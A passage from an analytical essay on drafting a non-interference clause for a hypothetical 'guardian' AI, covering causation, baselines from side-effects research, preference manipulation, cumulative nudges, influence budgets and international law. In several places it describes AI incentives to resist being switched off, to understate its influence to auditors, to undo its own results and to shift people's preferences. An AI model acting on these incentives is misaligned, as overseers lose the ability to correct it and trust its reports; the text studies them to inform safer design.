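| Shall not cause coercion, read as in *Kennedy* | Breach | No breach | No breach | Doubtful | No breach |
| Shall not cause coercion, read broadly | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Shall not knowingly bring about coercion | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach if the guardian foresaw it |

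On the *Kennedy* reading, a clause that says "cause" forbids almost nothing more than one that says "do", because a free and informed act breaks the chain of causation. English courts don't always read "cause" that way. In a 1998 case, the Empress Car Company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap. Somebody, perhaps a vandal, opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution. In *Kennedy*, the Lords treated that decision as specific to pollution law. A drafter who writes "cause" without defining it therefore doesn't know whether the clause covers the paid inspector. On the broader reading from the Empress case, the guardian is responsible for every stranger who reacts badly to something it published.

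"Knowingly bring about" covers all four of the original intermediaries without any theory of innocent agents or organizations, and it excuses surprises. The difficulty is that very little surprises a guardian. Suppose it publishes a true accident report that 10,000 people read, and each reader independently has a one in 1,000 chance of threatening a director. The chance that at least one of them does so is

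1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

or about 99.995 per cent. The guardian cannot say who will do it, but it knows that somebody will. English juries may infer that a defendant intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain, so on a strict reading the guardian must keep the report to itself.

Replacing "knowingly" with "purposely" would allow the report, because the guardian doesn't publish it to get anyone threatened. The change would also let the guardian choose, from several honest reports, the one most likely to set off useful threats, as long as nobody could prove that this was its reason.

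If drafters keep "knowingly", the guardian has a reason not to predict how people will react to what it tells them. Criminal law addresses this problem through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing the truth if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. To apply the doctrine to a guardian, an inspector would have to show that the guardian suspected what the campaigner would do and chose not to make a forecast it could easily have made.

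## What the guardian's influence should be measured against

Anyone who claims that the guardian changed a director's choice is comparing that choice with one she made earlier or would have made in other circumstances. The baseline is that earlier or hypothetical situation. Effect-based clauses and path-specific objectives both need a baseline, and Nozick needed one to distinguish threats from offers.

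For a guardian there are at least five candidates:

- the starting day: what directors planned to do when the guardian's designers switched it on;
- the world without a guardian: what they would do now if nobody had ever built it;
- silence at this step: what they would do if the guardian had skipped only its latest act;
- a trusted default policy: what they would do if the guardian had followed routine rules that people approved in advance, or if a human expert had acted in its place;
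- informed choice: what they would do if they knew the relevant facts.

### One act and several measurements

Suppose, with invented figures, that the guardian sends letters, after which 33 of the 100 laboratories run the risky experiment. When the guardian started, 50 planned to run it. The materials have become cheaper since then, so without a guardian 60 would run it today. The guardian's earlier acts had already lowered the number to 35, where it would have stayed without the latest letters. If every director were well informed, 42 would run it.

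| Baseline | Laboratories that go ahead | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting day | 50 | 17 |
| World without a guardian | 60 | 27 |
| Silence at this step | 35 | 2 |
| Informed choice | 42 | 9 |

If the clause lets the guardian change up to ten decisions, the guardian has violated it under the first two baselines but not under the other two.

If the guardian's influence is measured against a trusted default policy, the result depends on which policy is chosen. If the policy required only a short safety bulletin, perhaps 48 laboratories would go ahead, and the guardian's influence would be 15. If it required a full inspection of every laboratory, perhaps 40 would go ahead, and the guardian's influence would be 7.

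Totals can also hide changes that cancel out. Perhaps five of the 33 laboratories that go ahead would stop if their directors were well informed. In that case, 14 of the laboratories that stop would go ahead if their directors were well informed, so 19 directors are choosing differently than they would if well informed, although the totals differ by only nine.

### Freezing the world

Much of what researchers know about baselines comes from work on side effects, the damage an AI does to things its goal doesn't mention. A common approach lowers the AI's score as the world moves away from a baseline, so a badly chosen baseline can give the AI a reason to do something nobody wanted.

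*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows this for the starting day with a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The AI only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so an AI penalized for departing from that state takes the dish off the belt.

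A guardian scored the same way would have a reason to discourage the ten laboratories that became interested when materials got cheaper, so that the number of experiments stayed at 50. It would be preventing people from changing their minds in order to show that it had not influenced them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced test environments for side effects, warns that this baseline counts all natural change as a side effect. The baseline's advantage is that it needs no calculation, because the 50 is a record of what directors planned, while the other baseline figures are estimates of what they would have done.

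### Undoing one's own results

Comparing the guardian's world with one that never had a guardian solves this problem, because changes that would have happened anyway no longer count. Krakovna and colleagues approximated such a world by assuming that the AI did nothing from the start, and found a different fault. In their second example, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the AI earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the AI, so after collecting its reward, the AI puts the vase back on the belt to match that outcome, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

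A guardian that had already received credit for preventing 27 experiments could likewise have a reason to persuade the directors to run them after all. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing an old change may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on it. A director who gave up her experiment two years ago may have sold the equipment and hired staff for another project.

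Some offsetting is welcome, as when a robot that opens the front door to go shopping closes it on the way out. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) therefore suggests keeping this baseline but rewarding the AI for as long as its result lasts, such as with a point for every moment the vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this gives the AI a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it would then stop earning points. A guardian that earned a point for every day without a catastrophe would have the same reason.

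The world without a guardian also becomes harder to estimate every year. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. After 40 years, some of the laboratories' directors would be people who would never have been born without the guardian, so there would be no answer to what they would have decided without it. Naiff and Goel would count only effects that somebody could have predicted. *SafeLife 1.0* deals with chance by simulating the world without the AI's actions many times and using the whole range of outcomes as the baseline. For the laboratories, that baseline might range from 52 to 68 experiments, which would put the guardian's influence between 19 and 35 experiments.

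### Effects already in motion

If the guardian's influence is measured against staying silent at this step, it has no reason to undo earlier results, because they are part of the baseline. But the baseline also includes any harm the guardian has already set in motion. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the AI does a moment later. The usual fix is to forecast the future with and without each act, and to penalize the AI for the broken vase when it lets go.

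In a 2020 post, which Flo summarized for the Alignment Newsletter, Krakovna described a case that this repair misses. A self-driving car accelerates towards its destination while a pedestrian further along the road is crossing at a red light. The car is penalized for the forecast collision as soon as it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the car gains nothing by braking and may be penalized for it.

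In the laboratory example, this baseline attributes only two decisions to the guardian, because the 25 it changed earlier are now part of the baseline. How such small measurements add up is a separate problem. Suppose the guardian had earlier set up an insurance scheme whose terms get stricter every quarter. The scheme counted as the guardian's influence once, when it was set up. If the guardian later relaxed the terms, more laboratories would go ahead than if it had stayed silent, and that would count as new influence.

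Naiff and Goel see some merit in a compromise that compares the guardian's influence with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start of a limited period, such as a year. The guardian would then have a reason to clean up after its recent acts but not to reverse old ones. It could still escape blame for effects that appear after the year is over.

### A default policy and an informed choice

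In some jobs, doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a highway, which will probably crash if it stops steering. They suggest a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the baseline is an AI that hands every decision to a human.

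Experimenters already use such baselines. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, for example, compared the AI's influence with that of printed arguments, so it measured what the AI added to ordinary written persuasion, not its total influence.

A default policy is a suitable baseline for a guardian that runs the laboratories' booking system. If the guardian did nothing, nobody could book any equipment, so a plain booking form with no box ticked is a more sensible comparison. But whoever writes the default policy also decides how much influence the guardian appears to have. Someone other than the guardian should write it, because generous rules would make the guardian's influence look small.

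Comparing people's decisions with informed choice shows whether they chose as they would have with good information, but not how they came to do so, so it isn't really a measure of influence. If the guardian did nothing, 60 laboratories would go ahead, compared with 42 if their directors were well informed, so an idle guardian would seem to have changed 18 decisions. If it lied to the directors and stopped exactly the 18 laboratories that would have stopped on the facts, its measured influence would be zero. Someone also has to decide which information counts, as with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

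### Why a guardian's silence is not neutral

Three of these comparisons depend, at least in practice, on the guardian being absent or doing nothing. An AI that does nothing has no effect on a vase, but people draw conclusions from inaction. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) starts from the ordinary case of seeing someone pick up their car keys and inferring that they are going out. It gives a way for an AI to avoid some unintended effects on beliefs, but only in certain cases.

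Suppose a director thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her set-up is dangerous. The guardian is known to warn 90 per cent of laboratories with dangerous set-ups and none with safe ones. If p is her initial estimate and w is the share of dangerous set-ups that get a warning, then by Bayes's rule

P(dangerous | no warning) = p(1 − w) / (1 − pw).

With p = 0.3 and w = 0.9, this is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 per cent. The guardian has reduced her estimate by 26 percentage points without doing anything. If she accepts risks of up to 20 per cent, she now goes ahead with an experiment she would have cancelled without a guardian. Silence would leave her estimate at 30 per cent only if w were zero, that is, if nobody expected warnings.

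Experimental evidence suggests that people reason roughly like this. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 1,568 social media users which news headlines they would consider sharing. Participants who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Another group saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines and would consider sharing 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones, even though the researchers had told them that an unstamped headline might simply be unchecked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that explaining the labelling policy does not remove the effect.

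The effect was much smaller in an earlier experiment with a less conspicuous warning, and a headline is less serious than a laboratory accident. But people would probably trust a guardian more than a fact-checker, and so infer more from its silence.

When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the effect disappeared, because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. A guardian could similarly tell each laboratory "checked, no fault found" or "not checked". Laboratories could then infer little from its silence, but only because it would be sending all of them messages, each of which could change a decision.

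Lindner and colleagues note that an AI that does nothing differs from one that was never deployed, because its presence alone can influence its surroundings. For example, if laboratories cut their own safety checks because they rely on the guardian, perhaps 66 of them would run the experiment under a guardian that had never acted, compared with 60 if nobody had built one.

### Preferences that the AI can change

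So far, the directors' preferences have stayed the same while their circumstances and beliefs changed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider people whose preferences also change, partly because of the AI. In the usual mathematical model of an AI's task, one fixed function scores every action. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the same action can get different scores at different times.

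Their main example is Bob, to whom an AI can show conspiracy theories. At first Bob dislikes this and scores it at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, and the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, then n steps of conspiracy theories are worth

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

The total is positive from the third step onwards, so the AI does better by converting Bob. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him such material and the converted Bob would want it always to, so no policy is best for both.

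Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers would fit a child who hates piano practice and comes to love it, and many people would side with that child's later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right goal.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" defines an AI's influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI and how they would develop if the AI always did nothing. The paper then examines eight possible goals for the AI and finds a serious fault in each.

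| Goal | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Favours any influence the person ends up liking |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holds people to preferences they may outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | Can still push the would-be poet Derek into a life he hates |
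| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the development of preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Can favour clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one "correct" set of preferences, for example informed ones | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still push people away from it |
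| ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) | That of every self the person could become, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

In Bob's case, ParetoUD forbids the AI to show him anything, because the original Bob would object.

The examples behind the table are small and invented, and one bad case is enough to count against a goal, so they don't show how often each goal would fail in practice. They also don't rule out a ninth goal that works. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

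The two most cautious goals have a further problem for a guardian, because both use inaction as the baseline and a guardian's inaction can also influence people. If its silence persuades a director that her set-up is safe, "no worse than inaction" means no worse than another kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and advise particular caution in those cases.

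### Proposals since 2024

In the most direct reply, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. In their proposal, the AI may move a person's preferences only so far from where a reference policy would have taken them, with one cap on each step and another on the total. The reference policy can vary with the setting, and might be minimal intervention or a human tutor.

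They also require that people endorse the whole course of events at the end, and that the AI does not worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences. On its own, the endorsement test would have the same fault as final reward, but the caps would reduce the damage because the AI could not change people much before asking them.

Kanwal and Tran present a framework but no experiments. They leave open the reference policy and the size of the caps, and say that these choices reflect moral commitments as well as facts. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is not good enough when people's existing preferences lead to harm such as addiction, discrimination or violence.

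*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which changes in a person's moral preferences an AI should follow. It argues that designers can't decide whether a change is legitimate until they know why it happened. A director may have become more cautious because she thought hard about accidents or because the guardian chose her reading, and her answers to a questionnaire could be the same in both cases. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that alignment methods still often treat preferences as fixed.

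### Choosing a baseline

An inspector who wants to know whether one round of letters mattered should compare it with sending no letters at that step. She could test this by having the guardian skip ten laboratories chosen at random, provided their directors don't find out that others received letters. To see how far the guardian has taken over a whole field of research, she should compare the field with how it would be without a guardian, when 27 more laboratories would go ahead.

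That comparison is safer in an outside audit than in the guardian's own score, where it would reward the guardian for undoing its results. An audit doesn't remove the motive entirely, because a guardian that expects to be switched off after a bad report also has a reason to make its influence look small. A record from the starting day would at least give auditors one figure that the guardian did not estimate. For everyday conduct, such as designing forms and timing bulletins, a published default policy is probably best. Informed choice helps answer a different question, whether the directors are better off for the guardian's influence.

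Facts cannot settle which of these the clause should protect, because people who agree on every figure in the example can still disagree about what the laboratories were entitled to. In the discussion below the post that Flo summarized, one reader wondered whether a baseline should take account of what ought to happen. The reply was that a baseline describes what happens by default, so that an AI is not blamed for things it did not cause. That is reasonable for a robot near a vase, but a non-interference clause exists to protect something people are entitled to. Someone who objects to all 27 changed decisions thinks the laboratories were entitled to decide as they would have without a guardian, mistakes included. Someone who objects only to the departures from informed choice thinks nobody is entitled to decisions made in ignorance.

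## Whether many small permitted influences add up to a forbidden one

A clause that judges the guardian's acts one at a time can permit a series of acts that it would forbid as a single act. For example, 400 tiny adjustments by the guardian might together lower a laboratory's chance of running an experiment from 60 per cent to 20, yet a limit of five percentage points per act would allow each one. Comparing each act with what would happen if the guardian stayed silent at that step also misses the total, because that baseline already includes the effects of earlier adjustments. Philosophers have long argued about whether acts that seem harmless one by one can be wrong together.

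### The harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times a day. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, so each of these Harmless Torturers can claim that his own act made no difference.

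A guardian that makes 400 small adjustments to one director's surroundings resembles the torturer in Parfit's Bad Old Days case, who causes one victim severe pain through many imperceptible increases. Parfit argues that the torturer acts wrongly because of the total effect of what he does. Likewise, the guardian cannot excuse its last adjustment as trivial when it also made the other 399. The case is harder if 400 separate AI systems make one adjustment each, or if the guardian asks 400 people for one small favour each.

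Parfit thinks that pain can get worse by too little to notice, but he prefers an explanation that does not depend on this, which is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that this leaves open who belongs to the set, since a torturer whose button changes nothing can deny that he is one of the people causing the pain. She considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's answer that people act together if each intends to do their part in a shared project, such as building a sandcastle. That would cover AI systems that knowingly work for the guardian, but not people who run its errands without knowing about the project. Nefsky also doubts that taking part can make an act wrong if the act has no effect on the harm.

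In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that many acts that seem too small to matter do have a chance of making a difference. His example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes a new order, so a shopper who doesn't know where she is in the sequence should expect to cause the suffering of one chicken on average. Decisions often work like this, because a director either postpones or goes ahead, and a small nudge changes only a few directors' decisions. The example fits less well when the guardian recommends novels that gradually change a director's tastes, and Kagan accepts that purely imperceptible differences need a more complicated answer.

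Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a short proof that also covers these cases. Suppose a lottery sets a discomfort machine to a random level from 0 to 999, and somebody may raise whatever level comes up by one. If no single step makes the victim worse off, raising the level is guaranteed to do no harm. But the victim then faces a random level from 1 to 1,000, which replaces a chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort and is clearly worse. So either some step does make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed not to make anyone worse off, and in both cases the excuse that one's own act made no difference fails.

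### Twenty nudges

To judge the guardian's acts together, drafters need a way to add them up. Percentage points don't work for long, because 700 of the guardian's adjustments would leave a laboratory with a chance of minus 10 per cent. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. If p is the chance that a laboratory runs the experiment, its odds are p / (1 − p), and

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A laboratory with a 60 per cent chance of running its experiment has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A nudge that lowers the log-odds by 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so the odds fall to 1.36 and the chance to 57.6 per cent. If 100 laboratories all start at 60 per cent and each receives this nudge, the expected number of experiments falls from 60 to about 58.

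Twenty independent nudges of this size lower the log-odds by 2. The odds fall to 1.5 × e^(−2), or about 0.2, so only about 17 laboratories go ahead. No single nudge lowers a laboratory's chance by more than 2.5 percentage points, half the threshold.

"Independent" here means that each nudge has its full effect regardless of the others. The table shows what happens under other assumptions (all the figures are invented).

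| Assumption | Laboratories that go ahead after 20 nudges |
|---|---|
| Every nudge has its full effect | 17 |
| The nudges overlap, and each has four-fifths of the effect of the one before | 48 |
| The nudges come monthly, and each loses a tenth of its remaining effect every month | 38 |
| Most directors have made up their minds: 60 laboratories start at 98 per cent and 40 at 3 per cent | 52 |

If nudges overlap this much, adding more leaves the number at about 48, so the guardian would do better to vary its methods. If they wear off, the guardian has to nudge every month to hold the number at about 36. When it stops, the directors return to their original inclinations, though some may already have sold their equipment.

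### How strong real nudges are

A nudge of 0.1 in log-odds is close to what government nudges achieve. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomized trials, involving 23 million people, from two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test nudges for public bodies. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 8 per cent. This implies a starting share of about 17.5 per cent and a change in log-odds of about 0.09.

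Trials in academic journals reported an average gain of 8.7 points, or about 0.4 in log-odds. Five nudges of that strength would have the same combined effect as the twenty in the example. But DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to journals' tendency to publish studies that found large effects, a bias made worse by small trials.

The same problem affects a larger 2022 review, in which Stephanie Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data and got 0.04 (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022). Another group of critics got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about climate measures that offer people no reward (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral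 interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, May 2026).

Whether the true average effect is 0.04 standard deviations or zero hardly matters for a city that sends one reminder letter, but it matters a great deal for a guardian that nudges many times. By a standard conversion, 0.04 standard deviations is about 0.07 in log-odds, and twenty independent nudges of that size would reduce the number of experiments from 60 to 26.

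The average may also be the wrong figure to look at. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different interventions produces a meaningless number. Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work even if the average one does not, in a passage quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022). A guardian could test thousands of nudges and keep the ones that work. Even sceptics tend to accept that default options work, and the ticked "postpone" box is a default option.

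### Drift that nobody intends

Small influences can also add up without anyone directing them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs on political questions, then to edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Readers didn't know which version they had, and they rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when it was the AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted paragraphs also came across as more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Models from three companies had effects in the same direction, which suggests that no single company's design was responsible.

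Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they preferred the AI's version to their own 63 per cent of the time. Warning them about the distortion did not lead them to edit more, and telling the model to preserve their position did not help either. Training a separate model to select less distorted text reduced the distortion but made users less willing to accept the text.

Sometimes the loss appears only across a group. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of academic writing, cites an experiment in which ideas from an AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. It also cites a loss of variety in argumentative essays. Using different companies' models may not prevent this, because styles converge across them too, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

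Other experiments introduced a bias on purpose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. The assistant changed what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reported the same effect with 2,582 participants, most of whom noticed neither the bias nor its influence. General warnings about bias did not reduce the effect, whereas labels on individual replies did weaken a manipulative chatbot's influence. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), people who wrote with an AI felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

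Evidence from everyday use is less direct. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Transcripts rarely show what users did next, so they looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as when the AI confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In separate data from users who gave feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year to late 2025, for unknown reasons. These conversations also received more approval than average, so a company that trains its models on approval could encourage them without meaning to.

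*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people did worse on their own and gave up more easily. It warns that such effects may accumulate, but does not show that they do. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study of 51 daily chatbot users, found that people's sense of gaining agency shapes how they use AI. It notes that the long-term effects in real life remain unclear.

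Unintended drift and deliberate steering can have the same result but need different remedies. Suppose that laboratories write their risk assessments with the guardian's help, and the assessments grow more cautious every year. Inspectors could test for steering with a copy of the guardian that scores higher when *more* laboratories run the experiment. If the guardian is steering, the copy should make the assessments bolder. If the caution is a quirk of training, it should persist whatever the guardian's goal. Removing the guardian's incentive to influence people would stop the steering but leave the quirk. The guardian might also notice the quirk, find that it serves its goal, and decide not to correct it.

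### A budget for influence

A cap on total influence would apply to drift as well as steering. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies such a cap for an AI that can only give advice. Write r for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message,

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)rₜ + η(1 − rₜ),

where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01, nothing fades and r starts at zero, the first message raises r by one percentage point. After 100 messages, the person follows the advice 63 per cent of the time.

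Checking r once, at launch, therefore gives little protection. Oberman also proves that a rule limiting each message's influence to the current value of r never excludes any message, because none can exceed that limit. A cap that the AI cannot move does limit how much control a person can lose from then on. Regularly resetting the relationship can remove the incentive to build reliance. In one example, an AI rewarded for approval gains by building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15, because it needs the extra round for the later gain to outweigh the initial loss.

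Neither a cap nor a reset undoes steering that has already happened. A cap also limits helpful influence, and a reset erases useful memory. A reset would be especially hard to apply to a guardian, because its designers could wipe the guardian's memory but not the directors'.

Differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, shows how a budget can work. (The comparison with a guardian is this text's own.) Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a method that adds random noise to its answers. M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set of possible answers S,

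P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

This means an answer can shift an observer's log-odds between the two databases by at most ε. Losses add up across queries, so ten queries with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1. The database's owner sets a budget for the total loss and stops answering when it runs out.

A similar clause might read, "The guardian shall not shift the log-odds of any person's decision by more than 0.5 in total." The guardian could then use only five of its twenty nudges, and about 48 laboratories would still go ahead. The words "in total" matter because a limit that reset every year would let the guardian bring that number down to 17 in four years. The clause would also forbid the warning about the cracked valve, because lowering a director's chance of going ahead from 60 per cent to 5 takes a shift of about 3.3 in log-odds, nearly seven times the limit.

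The comparison with differential privacy fails when influences combine. Differential privacy uses noise with a known distribution, so a theorem guarantees the limit on the total privacy loss, but there is no such theorem for persuasion. Suppose the guardian announces in one bulletin that valves with serial numbers beginning with 7 tend to crack, and in another lists the serial numbers of every laboratory's valves. Neither bulletin alone would worry a laboratory director, but together they might persuade her to stop her experiment. Measuring each bulletin's influence separately and adding the results would give a total near zero.

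### Who keeps the account

Because the guardian has a reason to report a low figure, outside auditors could run a longer version of the random test used for a single round of letters. The guardian would leave 50 laboratories alone for several years, and the auditors would compare them with the other 50. Chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about ten percentage points, so the auditors could not detect one nudge worth 2.4 points, but they could easily detect twenty nudges that added up to 43 points.

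Drafters also have to decide whether each account covers only what the guardian does to a director or what anyone does to her. Parfit's Single Torturer raises the same issue. Only one torturer comes to work, but natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch on each torture machine would. He turns each switch once. Parfit is inclined to think this wrong, but knows many people who disagree. Suppose 19 companies have each moved a director's log-odds by 0.1, and the guardian then moves them by another 0.1. An account of the guardian's acts alone shows 0.1, though her log-odds have moved by 2 in total.

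Tracking influence on each person separately can miss its effect on a group. If the guardian lowers every voter's log-odds of supporting a proposal by 0.1, support falls from 51 per cent to about 48.5 and the proposal fails, although the guardian has used only a fifth of its budget for each voter. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises a similar concern about large numbers of people writing with the same biased model. Drafters could also cap the guardian's effect on a group's decision, but they would have to choose which groups to count, and a single director belongs to a laboratory, a profession and a country.

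Influence also spreads from person to person. Suppose the guardian persuades a funder, who then persuades 30 directors. If the guardian's account records only its influence on the funder, the guardian can move the whole field while recording very little influence. If the account includes the directors, somebody has to trace the influence from the funder to the directors and on to the people they persuade. If every two laboratories that stop lead one more to stop, on average, then ten laboratories persuaded directly eventually become twenty that have stopped.

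Any cap must also stay outside the guardian's control. Oberman points out that the people who run an institution that enforces a cap also use AI. Auditors who rely on the guardian for advice may gradually accept a higher limit, and each increase may be too small for anyone to object to.

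## How international law drafted and applied its ban on intervention

For decades, states have drafted non-interference clauses and sued each other over them. These rules are the closest existing law to a guardian AI's non-interference clause, because they protect a state's right to run its own affairs from stronger states that want it to act differently.

### The UN Charter and the 1970 declaration

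Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The clause is means-based, and the governments that wrote it kept it narrow on purpose. At the founding conference in San Francisco, Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic measures, and delegates rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 2.

Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council orders enforcement measures to deal with a threat to peace. The illustrative guardian's exception for listed catastrophes has the same structure, and the Council's record suggests that such exceptions grow. The Council has found that a military coup in Haiti and, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa were threats to peace. However, it can act only if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five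 permanent members vetoes the decision, whereas a guardian would rely on its own estimate of the danger.

Neither article forbids a state from meddling in another's affairs by means short of force. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970) added two bans that do, one much broader than the other. The broader ban denies every state the right to intervene in another's affairs "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever", and condemns all forms of interference. The second forbids economic, political or other measures that *coerce* a state into giving up the free use of its sovereign rights.

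A literal reading of the wide ban would outlaw ordinary diplomacy, since governments employ diplomats largely to change what other governments decide. States accepted the declaration without a vote, probably in part because each could emphasize the ban it preferred. In 1981, the General Assembly tried to spell out a wide ban that also covered hostile propaganda. Twenty-two states, mostly Western, voted against it, and the text never gained the same authority as the declaration.

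### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s, the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued in 1984, and in *Case concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) the International Court of Justice had to decide what the ban on intervention forbids. The United States had not accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes of this kind under treaties such as the UN Charter, so the court relied on customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

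The judges held that an unlawful intervention has two elements. It concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it uses coercion to affect that decision. They called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention.

| What the United States did | Did it breach the ban on intervention? |
|---|---|
| Armed and trained the contras | Yes, and it was also an unlawful use of force |
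| Gave the contras money | Yes, though money alone was not a use of force |
| Gave humanitarian aid | Not if the aid went to everyone in need, and not only to the contras and their dependants |
| Ended economic aid, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and then stopped all trade | No |

The economic measures and the support for the contras both put pressure on the Nicaraguan government to change its policies, so an effect-based clause would have condemned both. The Court found in a few lines that the economic measures were not an intervention. Elsewhere in the judgment, it reasoned that a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. The United States had made such a promise in a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, so the embargo still broke that treaty.

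By this reasoning, a guardian could withdraw free computing time from the laboratories whenever it liked. But the 1956 treaty suggests that drafters could remedy this without a theory of coercion, by listing the services that the guardian must keep providing whatever the laboratories do. An inspector could then check for breaches without asking why a service stopped.

The judges also refused to let motives decide the case. The United States said it was protecting El Salvador from rebels whom Nicaragua was arming, but the Court found that this was not lawful self-defence. It also held that a state intervenes when it tries to coerce a government by supporting armed groups that want to overthrow that government, even if the state's own aim is more modest. Under a clause modelled on this judgment, good intentions would not excuse a guardian's intervention either.

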